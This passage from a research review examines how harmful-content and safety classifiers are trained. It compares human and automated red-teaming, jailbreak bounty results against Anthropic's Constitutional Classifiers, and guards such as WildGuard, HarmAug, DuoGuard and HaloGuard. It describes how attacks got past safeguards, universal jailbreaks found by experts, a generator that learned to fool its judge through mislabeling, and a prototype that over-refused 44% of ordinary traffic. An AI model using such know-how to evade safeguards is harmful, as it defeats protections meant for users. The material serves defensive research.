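| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

A single average score would not show that Perspective reacted to hostile words regardless of how they were used, or that SiftNinja flagged very little content of any kind.

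Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for Vidgen and colleagues' first classifier to 95% for their last. The second classifier correctly identified 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones. The fourth correctly identified 95% and 93%, so this loop didn't achieve high recall by producing many false alarms, at least on this test.

The test was not fully independent, however. From the second round on, annotators targeted much the same weaknesses that HateCheck covers, two researchers worked on both projects, and 21 entries match HateCheck cases almost word for word. HateCheck's cases are also short and unambiguous, and leave out humour and anything that depends on context. A high score rules out particular faults but gives little indication of how a classifier will perform on random posts, where the classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did so badly. Developers in other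 languages can use *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten.

### Is text that fools a classifier better training data?

Neither hate speech study shows that adversarial examples are better in general, because each study's models did best on tests that resembled their own training data. The strongest experiment on this point comes from question answering. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool, so the results can't be due to better writers choosing one of the tasks. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied tests from other sources.

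The number of rounds may matter, too. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), which also dealt with a task other than hate speech, compared the methods over 20 rounds on a test set that experts assembled. Ordinary examples raised accuracy faster at first and then stopped helping, while adversarial examples led to higher accuracy in the long run, especially when the researchers updated the model after each round. A developer with a small budget might therefore do better to collect ordinary examples first and start red-teaming once the gains level off.

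### Letting a model ask the questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search for a chatbot's failures. Their method has three steps:

1. A generator writes test questions.
2. The chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier, acting as judge, scores each answer for offensiveness, and the researchers keep the questions that led to bad answers.

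The generator was Gopher, DeepMind's general-purpose language model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot was the same model with different instructions. From a one-line prompt, Gopher wrote half a million conversation-opening questions, and the judge classified 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444, as offensive. The researchers then used the questions that drew offensive answers to steer or train the generator towards similar ones, which raised the rate to over 40% in the most aggressive version.

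This method does not need a very harmful generator. The generator has to write fluent, varied questions on a given topic, but the harmful text comes from the chatbot's replies. Only 2.3% of the first batch of questions were themselves offensive, and at most 19% in later versions, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries. An ordinary model can therefore find the bad replies needed to train a classifier that checks a chatbot's output, provided that some chatbot still gives them. That condition is getting harder to meet. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks by people, found that chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew larger.

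A generator that produces training data for a classifier of users' requests must write the harmful text itself. Perez and colleagues didn't test such a generator, and they didn't train a classifier on the answers they found. Their results show how many failures a model can uncover, which is only indirect evidence about how useful those failures are as training data.

Their judge also depended on people, since it learned what counts as offensive from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, the same human-written collection that supplied the comparison questions.

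### Fooling the judge

When people red-team a classifier, they decide whether their own text is harmful. An automated system usually relies on a judge model's score, and a search that rewards high scores will find the judge's errors along with real failures. In one "success" from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot was asked whether a cat is a good friend and politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans. The judge rated this reply 99% likely to be toxic. A classifier trained on such examples would learn to flag harmless text. The paper also reports that none of its human participants got a score above 50%, possibly in part because they were looking for toxic answers rather than the judge's mistakes.

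The problem gets worse when the generator learns directly from the classifier's errors. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator for examples on which a small safety classifier did badly. A classifier also does badly on mislabeled examples, so the generator soon learned to write safe text under unsafe labels and unsafe text under safe ones.

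In a simpler version, Ilin and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned the generator on difficult examples and sampled 10,000 new ones. The classifier's F1 rose by two to four points on three test sets but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages and the test the team most wanted to improve. Average precision on ToxicChat rose from 0.74 to 0.78, so the classifier had become better at ranking messages, but its cutoff for flagging them worked less well. The generator was a version of Dolphin, a family of open models whose maker removed refusals from the training data. The team did not try an ordinary model in its place, so the experiment can't show whether using a model trained without refusals helped.

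Developers can reduce these problems by filtering the attacks that automated search finds. Sharma and colleagues found that training on every successful attack made their classifiers flag too many harmless requests, so they filtered the attacks and added a similar number of harmless queries on the same topics.

### Cost, coverage and labels

Automated red-teaming is far cheaper per example. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour and also had to cover training, two expert supervisors and a platform that returned the classifier's verdict in real time. Generating the texts in *PersonaHate* cost $120 in fees, which would have paid for less than a day of one annotator's work. Automation also spares people from spending months writing and reading hate. Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, takes that benefit seriously but argues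 that automation should make human red-teamers more skilled as well as faster, because relying on it too much can weaken the judgment that makes them useful.

Human and automated red-teaming each find cases that the other misses. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive answers in Perez and colleagues' experiment, 37 never appeared in the human-written dataset. Automated red-teaming can also fill known gaps. *StepSafe* (2026) describes training data for a monitor that stops AI agents before they do something unsafe. Recordings of agents at work contained few reporting faults or failures to respond to incidents. Adding 512 red-teamed violations, each paired with a harmless counterpart, multiplied the share of reporting faults in the data by 7.9 and the share of failures to respond by 3.2.

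Both people and models tend to repeat whatever works. In the most aggressive version of Perez and colleagues' search, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The 2026 experiment *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured a 37% to 39% drop in the variety of attempts at the same behaviour by the twelfth round. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators also reused one sentence pattern with different groups until the team banned it, and some wrote unrealistic entries to exploit a weakness they had been told to target. Unlike with the models, a supervisor could discuss these problems with the annotators and change the instructions for the next round.

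Human labels are better founded, but annotators still disagree. In DynaHate's second round, their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.55 in the third round and 0.52 in the fourth, as the entries became subtler and closer to real posts. Experts reviewed about 1,000 disputed entries in each of those two rounds. Examples near a policy's boundary are the most useful for training a classifier, but people are also least sure how to label them.

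### WildGuard, with one source removed at a time

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how the sources compare. Its classifier, based on the open model Mistral 7B, detects harmful user requests, harmful chatbot replies and refusals. About 87% of its 86,759 training items are synthetic, 11% contain requests that annotators wrote for earlier projects, and 2% are requests from real users.

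GPT-4, an ordinary commercial model, wrote the harmful synthetic requests from a list of specific topics. It also wrote harmless lookalikes, such as a question about the safest way to strike a match. Rao and colleagues then had many of the requests disguised in ways that real users had tried. So in 2024 a model with safety training could still supply harmful requests on a large scale. But the team expected GPT-4 to refuse to write some of the harmful replies, and took replies from a pool of eight other models, three of them versions of Dolphin.

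The WildGuard paper then retrains the classifier with one source left out each time. The table shows F1 for detecting harmful requests and harmful replies. The public tests come from other projects, while WildGuard's own test set is labeled by humans but comes from the same synthetic process as most of its training data.

| Source removed | Items removed | Requests, public tests | Requests, own test | Replies, public tests | Replies, own test |
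|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Synthetic, disguised | 40,400 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Synthetic, direct | At least 31,500 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| Real users | 1,900 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Annotators | 9,500 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |

On the five public tests of requests, removing 1,900 real users' requests from the training data lowered average F1 by 2.2 points, more than removing 40,400 disguised synthetic ones did. Nearly all of that loss came from one test, ToxicChat, where F1 fell by 10.3 points, accounting for 2.1 points of the average drop. ToxicChat's messages come from a chatbot demonstration run by the research group LMSYS, and so does one of the two collections that supplied the real requests. The real requests therefore helped mainly on the test that shared a source with some of them.

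Each source helps most on tests that resemble it, as with the hate speech generators. Performance on the public tests of replies fell six points without the annotators' requests, the largest drop in the table. Two of those four tests use requests based on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied most of the annotators' requests. The synthetic disguised requests mattered most on WildGuard's own test set, where F1 on disguised requests fell from 85.5 to 77.1 without them.

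We can also learn less about human red-teaming from these results than the term "annotator-written" suggests. About 6,000 of the 9,500 requests were ordinary, harmless ones, only 243 came directly from Anthropic's collection of red-team attacks, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. Because Rao and colleagues removed sources without replacing them, the classifiers trained on different amounts of data. On most tests, using all the sources worked better than leaving any one out, but the experiment can't show which source would be best for the same number of examples. The researchers also never removed the Dolphin models' replies on their own, so we don't know whether the classifier needed models that don't refuse.

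*SingGuard-NSFA* also supports mixing sources. For every model size, its generated and augmented examples together gave better results than either alone, on a measure that leaves out one domain. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) at DynamoAI, a company that develops guard models, go further. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, they report that classifiers trained on their synthetic data outperform those trained on real data. Their generator was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, an ordinary open model, which is further evidence that a harmful generator isn't always needed. But the comparison may be uneven, because the team could write a policy for the generator to suit each task, while the "real" examples came from another dataset on the same subject when a test set had no training data.

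### No comparison at equal cost

Recent studies don't settle whether human or automated red-teaming is the better source of training data. They count successful attacks, but they don't train the same classifier on what each method finds for the same budget. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that required creativity. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that even success rates are hard to compare, because human skill varies widely and a machine can make many more attempts for the same cost. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) addresses a different question by comparing the instructions given to people and to models.

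Showing that examples are difficult for a classifier doesn't replace such a comparison either. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that one guard model classified 56% of its synthetic queries about self-harm as safe, but only 14% of human-written ones. The synthetic queries may be better at exposing the guard's weaknesses. They may also be less clearly harmful. If so, some of the "safe" verdicts were reasonable, and training the guard to treat those queries as harmful would make it worse.

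Having people and models work together is better supported. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) gave human red-teamers software tools to help them find mistakes in a classifier for violent fiction. The resulting examples made the classifier harder to fool without hurting its performance on ordinary text, but an attempt to fine-tune a language model to do the attacking failed. Models have improved a lot since then, so such an attempt may work today. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), which produced a German hate speech dataset, cites evidence that suggestions from a generator help annotators work faster and fool the classifier more often. The generator can be an ordinary one, even if many of its suggestions are poor, because a person decides which to keep and how to label them.

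## Guarding chatbots with data from unreleased models

Unlike most outside researchers, AI companies can get harmful text from their own helpful-only models, which they don't train to refuse. Anthropic used one to write training data for Constitutional Classifiers, the chatbot safeguard that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025.

These classifiers are meant to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a chatbot's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable answers to most of them, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

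### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The permitted part is longer. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the permitted part includes ordinary chemistry, such as how bread ferments, and everyday requests, such as how to make a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only requests about chemical weapons.

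Sharma and colleagues turn the lists into training data as follows:

1. The helpful-only model writes queries that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those queries.
3. Another model removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses.
4. The team paraphrases the examples, translates them and disguises them in ways that attackers are known to use, often combining several changes.
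5. In some versions, automated red-teaming adds new attacks, also written by a helpful-only model. Together with matching harmless queries, these make up less than 2% of the training examples.
6. The team adds pools of harmless queries and answers, which it collected from outside contractors and not from users' conversations.

So people still contributed to the data, but by this account only to the harmless side.

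The researchers also used the helpful-only model for testing. Its answers set the standard for how much detail an attack had to extract to count as a success. When building a set of test attacks, the researchers discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer even from this model.

### Judging an unfinished answer

One classifier checks what the user types, and another checks the chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still writing it. The second needs a verdict after every token, but each training example has just one label, for the whole text. The training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) deals with this by asking for a forecast at every token:

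loss = λ · *N* + Σₜ *B*(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the full text is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after the first *t* tokens, of the probability that the full text will be harmful. *B* is the penalty for errors in that estimate, −log *p*ₜ for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. *N* is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model close to what it learned about language, and λ sets its weight.

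Suppose a harmless reply has four tokens and the classifier scores them 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the four penalties add up to 1.12. But if the threshold were 0.5, the system would have stopped the reply at the second token. Sharma and colleagues therefore also use the highest score so far, or running maximum, which changes the scores to 0.05, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 and raises the penalty to 2.80. This matches what the user experiences, but it can make training unstable because training corrects only the highest-scoring token. The team starts with the separate scores and shifts gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

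A classifier could still stop a harmful reply too late. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 replies to attacks and cut each one where the output classifier would have stopped it. The system blocked 96.7% of the attacks at some point, and in 117 cases (1.2%) the part a user would already have seen was harmful.

### Results from two different systems

The best-known results of the 2025 paper come from two systems, and it is easy to read them as describing one.

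| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Automated red-teaming data | Included | Left out |
| Who attacked it | People, for an estimated 4,720 hours | Nobody; the team ran prepared attacks |
| Result | No report answered all ten test questions | Over 95% of attacks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
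| Effect on ordinary users | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

People spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours looking for weaknesses in the earlier system, and the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the low end of that range. About 183 people actively took part, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in rewards. But that system refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable and also much easier to secure. The later system is practical, adding 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, but people did not spend thousands of hours looking for its weaknesses.

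In an experiment that partly connects the two, the researchers replayed a sample of the human attacks against several set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, 14% against the normal chatbot, 2% once they added the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against an improved version with the prototype's subject matter, which refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. Nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved version, though, so the test was easier than a new round of red-teaming would have been.

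People also got further against the prototype than "no universal jailbreak" might suggest. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's on more than six of the ten questions. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the contest aimed only for a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper justifies its focus on universal jailbreaks partly with a rough calculation: if a process has 50 steps that must all succeed, the best participant's partial access would cut the chance of success about 100,000-fold. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a mistake. People can ask again, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

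The paper on the original contest reports no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one was found in a bug bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers. It was therefore probably found during the public demonstration that Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

The low overall refusal rate also doesn't show how refusals differ between users. The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the chatbot itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a very difficult chemistry test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

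### Which training data helped

In the paper's experiments, classifiers trained on more of the synthetic data caught substantially more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Applying more kinds of rewriting generally helped too.

The clearest result is that harmless data made the classifiers more robust. When Sharma and colleagues added examples generated from the permitted list to the general pools of harmless text, robustness improved by over 40%. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful text because a classifier that rarely confuses the two can use a lower threshold without flagging more harmless text. Leaving out any one of the three groups on the permitted list made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. An ordinary chatbot could have written two of those groups, so a good part of the benefit didn't depend on a model that writes harmful text.

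Automated red-teaming data improved the prototype, but the team left it out of the later system because the accompanying harmless queries were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the boundary between the two. Some attacks got past the safeguards without getting the chatbot to answer the question, and training on those made the classifiers worse.

The researchers also compared their trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions. They tested it with no examples, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The smaller trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less than all three versions. This is good evidence that training on many examples is worthwhile even when a capable model can be given the policy directly.

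The helpful-only model was useful for generating examples but was a poor starting point for the classifier. Classifiers that started from a base model (one trained only to predict text) did better than those that started from the finished chatbot or the helpful-only model.

None of these experiments varied the source of the harmful text. The paper has no classifier trained on human-written attacks alone or on harmful text from an ordinary chatbot. It shows that data from a helpful-only model can train a strong safeguard, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been.

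### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors. It compares four systems. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
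|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The previous generation's output classifier read the reply without the request, and attackers learned to exploit this. An exchange classifier reads both together. The researchers made one by letting their existing input classifier read the reply as well, with no special training. The improvement in the second row therefore can't be due to new training data written for the task. It also may not be entirely real, because chance could easily produce the gap between 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts and two in 226,000.

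The next step reduced the computing time the system needs. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, its false alarms use extra computing time but don't bother users.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The chatbot already computes those activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. In tests on stored attacks, the two tended to make different mistakes, which is why they work better together.

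The probe also needed a different loss. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the 2025 loss pushes the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The new loss weights each token's penalty in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens. A token with a *z*ₜ of 3 therefore counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a *z*ₜ of −4. The probe can then call the opening harmless with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.

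Two of the headline improvements depend on the choice of baseline. The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the system it replaced. Compared with that earlier system, compute fell about 29-fold. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's system, which guarded a different chatbot at a different time. Within the 2026 comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates.

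Nearly all of these gains seem to come from the architecture and newer underlying models, since the researchers kept the same recipe for synthetic data. In the only result on the amount of data, and in contrast to the 2025 experiments, the probe learned from about a quarter of the examples and did not improve with more. The probe is a weighted sum with far less capacity than a full language model, so this doesn't mean that the larger classifiers had enough data. The paper lists better data as future work, including automated red-teaming, examples closer to real traffic and examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

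People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the same paper reports that testers found four attacks that got the previous generation to answer every question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It also reports that experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the bounty's participants had missed.

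Anthropic used this final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it has a working safeguard built on harmful text from an unpublished model without refusal training. The strongest argument for publishing such a model is that the defence can't work otherwise. Anthropic's system rules that argument out, at least for a company that can train the model itself. The argument could still apply to outside defenders who can't, and several teams have tried to get similar results from models that anyone can download.

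### HarmAug: harmful requests from a small open model

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone. They trained a 435-million-parameter model to imitate Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard, using the training half of the WildGuard data. The harmful requests in that data weren't varied enough, so they had Gemma, a small open chatbot from Google, write 100,000 more. Gemma normally refuses to write such requests, but they got around this without retraining it. Other models then wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels. The model that wrote the harmful answers had been fine-tuned on a few adversarial examples.

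Lee and colleagues compared this with EDA, the program that shuffles and replaces words, and with GFN, a generator trained specifically to write requests that the guard scores as harmful. The comparison with GFN is one of the few tests of a purpose-built harmful generator against an ordinary model. Two of the four test sets contain only requests, and the other two contain requests with replies. The table averages the results for each pair and lists F1 before average precision.

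| Added to the training data | Requests only | Requests with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 / 73.5 | 79.4 / 85.7 |
| EDA | 64.1 / 77.7 | 78.5 / 85.5 |
| GFN (purpose-built) | 66.0 / 74.9 | 79.5 / 86.1 |
| Gemma (HarmAug) | 67.6 / 81.7 | 79.5 / 85.5 |

For requests, text from Gemma, the ordinary model, raised average precision by 8 points, compared with just over 1 for text from GFN, the purpose-built generator. A plausible reason is that a generator rewarded for high harm scores keeps producing the kind of request the guard already recognises, but the comparison doesn't test this. EDA achieved about half of Gemma's gain in average precision without any generator, though it lowered F1.

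Nothing helped much when the guard classified requests together with replies. The harmful answers from the specially fine-tuned model brought no visible benefit, perhaps because the WildGuard data already contained plenty of answers. Llama Guard 3 also set the labels, so the small guard may have learned to repeat its mistakes.

### DuoGuard: training the generator and the classifier against each other

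Gemma wrote its requests without any feedback from the classifier. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, added that feedback. Their system, DuoGuard, starts from openly available labelled data, mostly in English. The generator takes one of these examples and writes a new text in a chosen language, which should keep the original label. The classifier tries to label it, and the two pursue opposite goals:

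min over *C*, max over *G*: average of [−log *C*(*y* | *x*)] − β · KL(*G*, *G*₀)

*C*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label *y* for the generated text *x*. The classifier is trained to make the first term small, and the generator is trained to make it large. KL measures how far the generator *G* has moved from its original version *G*₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the generator could fool the classifier with gibberish.

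Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing only its own behaviour. With a suitable β, repeated updates approach the equilibrium at a steady rate. The proof assumes that both players can choose any probability distribution, which real neural networks can't, and that a generated text keeps its label.

The practical version runs in rounds. The generator writes several variants of each example, and the team adds those the classifier gets wrong to the training set. The team also trains the generator to favor these over the variants the classifier got right. It then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set, starting from scratch to keep training stable.

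The weak point is the assumption that generated texts still fit their labels. When one doesn't, the classifier can appear to have made a mistake, and the system rewards the generator for producing it. This happened to Ilin and colleagues. Deng and colleagues limit the problem by using filtering and having the generator check its own output.

DuoGuard's classifier has only 500 million parameters. In tests covering four languages, it beat guards of similar size by more than 20% on average and larger ones by about 10%. Other teams trained those guards on different data, often mainly in English, so the gap reflects the choice of seed data and languages as well as the adversarial game. The system rewards the generator equally for harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags and harmful text that it misses, so it doesn't reward harmfulness as such.

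### HaloGuard: an open version of the constitutional method

The closest open counterpart to Anthropic's system is *HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware, a small American company, published in July 2026. It checks users' requests. Its training set has 1.26 million prompts, about 65% of them harmless, generated from a constitution with 2,940 subcategories. Ordinary models, including versions of Qwen, Grok and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, translated part of the English data into 46 other languages.

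Refusals were a problem here too. The team's filter looked for English phrases, so a Swahili refusal entered the data labeled harmless. The team now compares the meaning of each translation with a list of typical refusals. An earlier design translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as dangerous. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The team fixed this by translating the harmless prompts as well.

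The smaller HaloGuard model averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven tests of harmful requests, and the larger averages about 92. Both beat every other open guard in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, the generated prompts imitate the style of real prompts, some of which came from the training splits of four of the seven tests. This probably gave HaloGuard an advantage over guards trained on other sources.

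Guarding the chatbot's replies turned out to be harder. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built a classifier that, like Anthropic's, scores a reply token by token. Training it requires examples of harmful answers, which chatbots with normal safety training tend not to write. The team used models with normal safety training to write refusals and cautious answers, and models with reduced safety training to write the harmful ones.

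The willing models tended to start answering at once, so only 2.2% of the 144,721 harmful replies contained any harmless text before the harm began. This was an unexpected problem, because a classifier could do well on such data by judging the request and ignoring the reply. To test whether the classifier had done this, Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs in which the same request had one safe reply and one that turned harmful partway through. The classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before anything harmful appeared.

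The team then wrote 106,043 corrective examples. They paired each safe reply with a harmful one that answers the same request in similar words, and about half of the harmful replies start out safe. They trained the model further on these examples, then averaged the new model's parameters with the old one's. F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 on six tests of classifying replies, and false positives fell by 38%.

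In an earlier attempt at the correction, different models wrote the safe and harmful twins. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the six ordinary tests rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each reply. This is the provenance problem again, but between two models rather than a model and a person. Developers who take all their harmful text from an uncensored model and all their harmless text from a normal chatbot are likely to have the same problem. Anthropic's recipe reduces the risk because its helpful-only model wrote both kinds of answer.

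### What the strongest open guards learned from

The table compares several open guards on the same six tests of chatbot replies, using scores that Lenin and colleagues compiled. Qwen3Guard comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Shieldstral is a 2026 guard that can also check images. Both guards learned from both collected and synthetic data.

| Guard | Parameters | Training examples | Average F1 |
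|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0, before correction | 0.8 billion | 479,000 | 72.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 87,000 | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 54.1 million | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | Over 1.19 million | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 585,000 | 83.6 |

The design of training examples seems to matter much more than their number, at least once a developer has tens of thousands. Shieldstral was trained on more than 600 times as many examples as WildGuard but scored only about one point higher. HaloGuard gained nearly 11 points from a correction that enlarged its training set by less than a quarter.

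Models that apply a written policy are also competitive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard averages 80.9, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 averages 80.2. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, averages only 68.9.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19% to wrong labels in the tests and 18% to disagreements about policy. Their own score is also somewhat inflated, because they chose the decision thresholds on the same six tests and designed the corrective data partly around the guard's errors on them. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each test and scoring on the other half gave 83.3, but that score still benefits from the corrective data. The finished guard misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuard's test set.

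### Did a helpful-only generator make a measurable difference?

None of these studies compared harmful examples written by a helpful-only model with examples written by an ordinary one as training data for classifiers. The finished classifiers' scores can't replace that comparison, because Anthropic's classifiers are not public and cover only weapons, while the open ones cover dozens of kinds of harm.

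Indirect evidence suggests that a helpful-only model is unnecessary for writing harmful requests, though the evidence is different for answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the harmful requests in WildGuard, and a small version of Gemma wrote more useful ones than a generator trained for the purpose. A harmful request also contains little dangerous information, so a chatbot reveals less by writing one than by answering it.

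Developers have repeatedly used models that don't refuse to produce harmful answers for training classifiers. Anthropic used a helpful-only model, WildGuard used models including versions of Dolphin, HarmAug used a specially fine-tuned model, and HaloGuard 2.0 used models with reduced safety training. Ordinary chatbots are probably an inconvenient source of complete harmful answers, since four teams chose alternatives. But their choice doesn't show that the resulting classifiers are better. HarmAug's extra answers had no clear effect, and HaloGuard's first classifier did badly despite training on more than 140,000 harmful answers.

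Weapons may be a special case, because the classifier has to distinguish a usable answer from a vague one. A small open model may write confident nonsense about a difficult technical subject, and a classifier trained on nonsense might learn only to recognise the topic. A helpful-only version of a company's best model can write answers with the same knowledge and style as the chatbot that the classifier will guard. If that match matters, the data would be more useful to the company that owns the model than to anyone guarding a different one. Anthropic could test this by training a second classifier on data that an ordinary model wrote from the same constitution, and then asking people to attack both classifiers.

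## Using the generator itself as the detector

Defenders can use a generator's text to train another model, but they can also use the generator's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. They can train the generator further to detect text it generated, or they can measure the probability it assigns to a post. If either method works better than an ordinary classifier, defenders have a reason to want the model itself and not just a sample of its output.

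### Grover and its own articles

The best-known example is Grover, a language model that *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced to write whole news articles. A user can supply a website, a date and a headline, and Grover writes an article in that website's style. It has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news instead of general web pages. Paid readers rated the trustworthiness of human-written propaganda at an average of 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42.

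Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a detector by adding a small layer that classifies an article as "human" or "machine" from the model's internal state at the end of the article. They trained it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on another 8,000. This setup resembles the position of a platform that has just blocked a fake news account, and so has plenty of real news but only a limited number of fakes from that source. For comparison, they trained GPT-2, BERT and FastText (a simple classifier based on short word sequences) on the same task. The table shows the percentage of articles each detector classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

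| Detector | Parameters | Articles by Grover, 1.5 billion | Articles by Grover, 355 million | Articles by Grover, 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
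| BERT | 110 million | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
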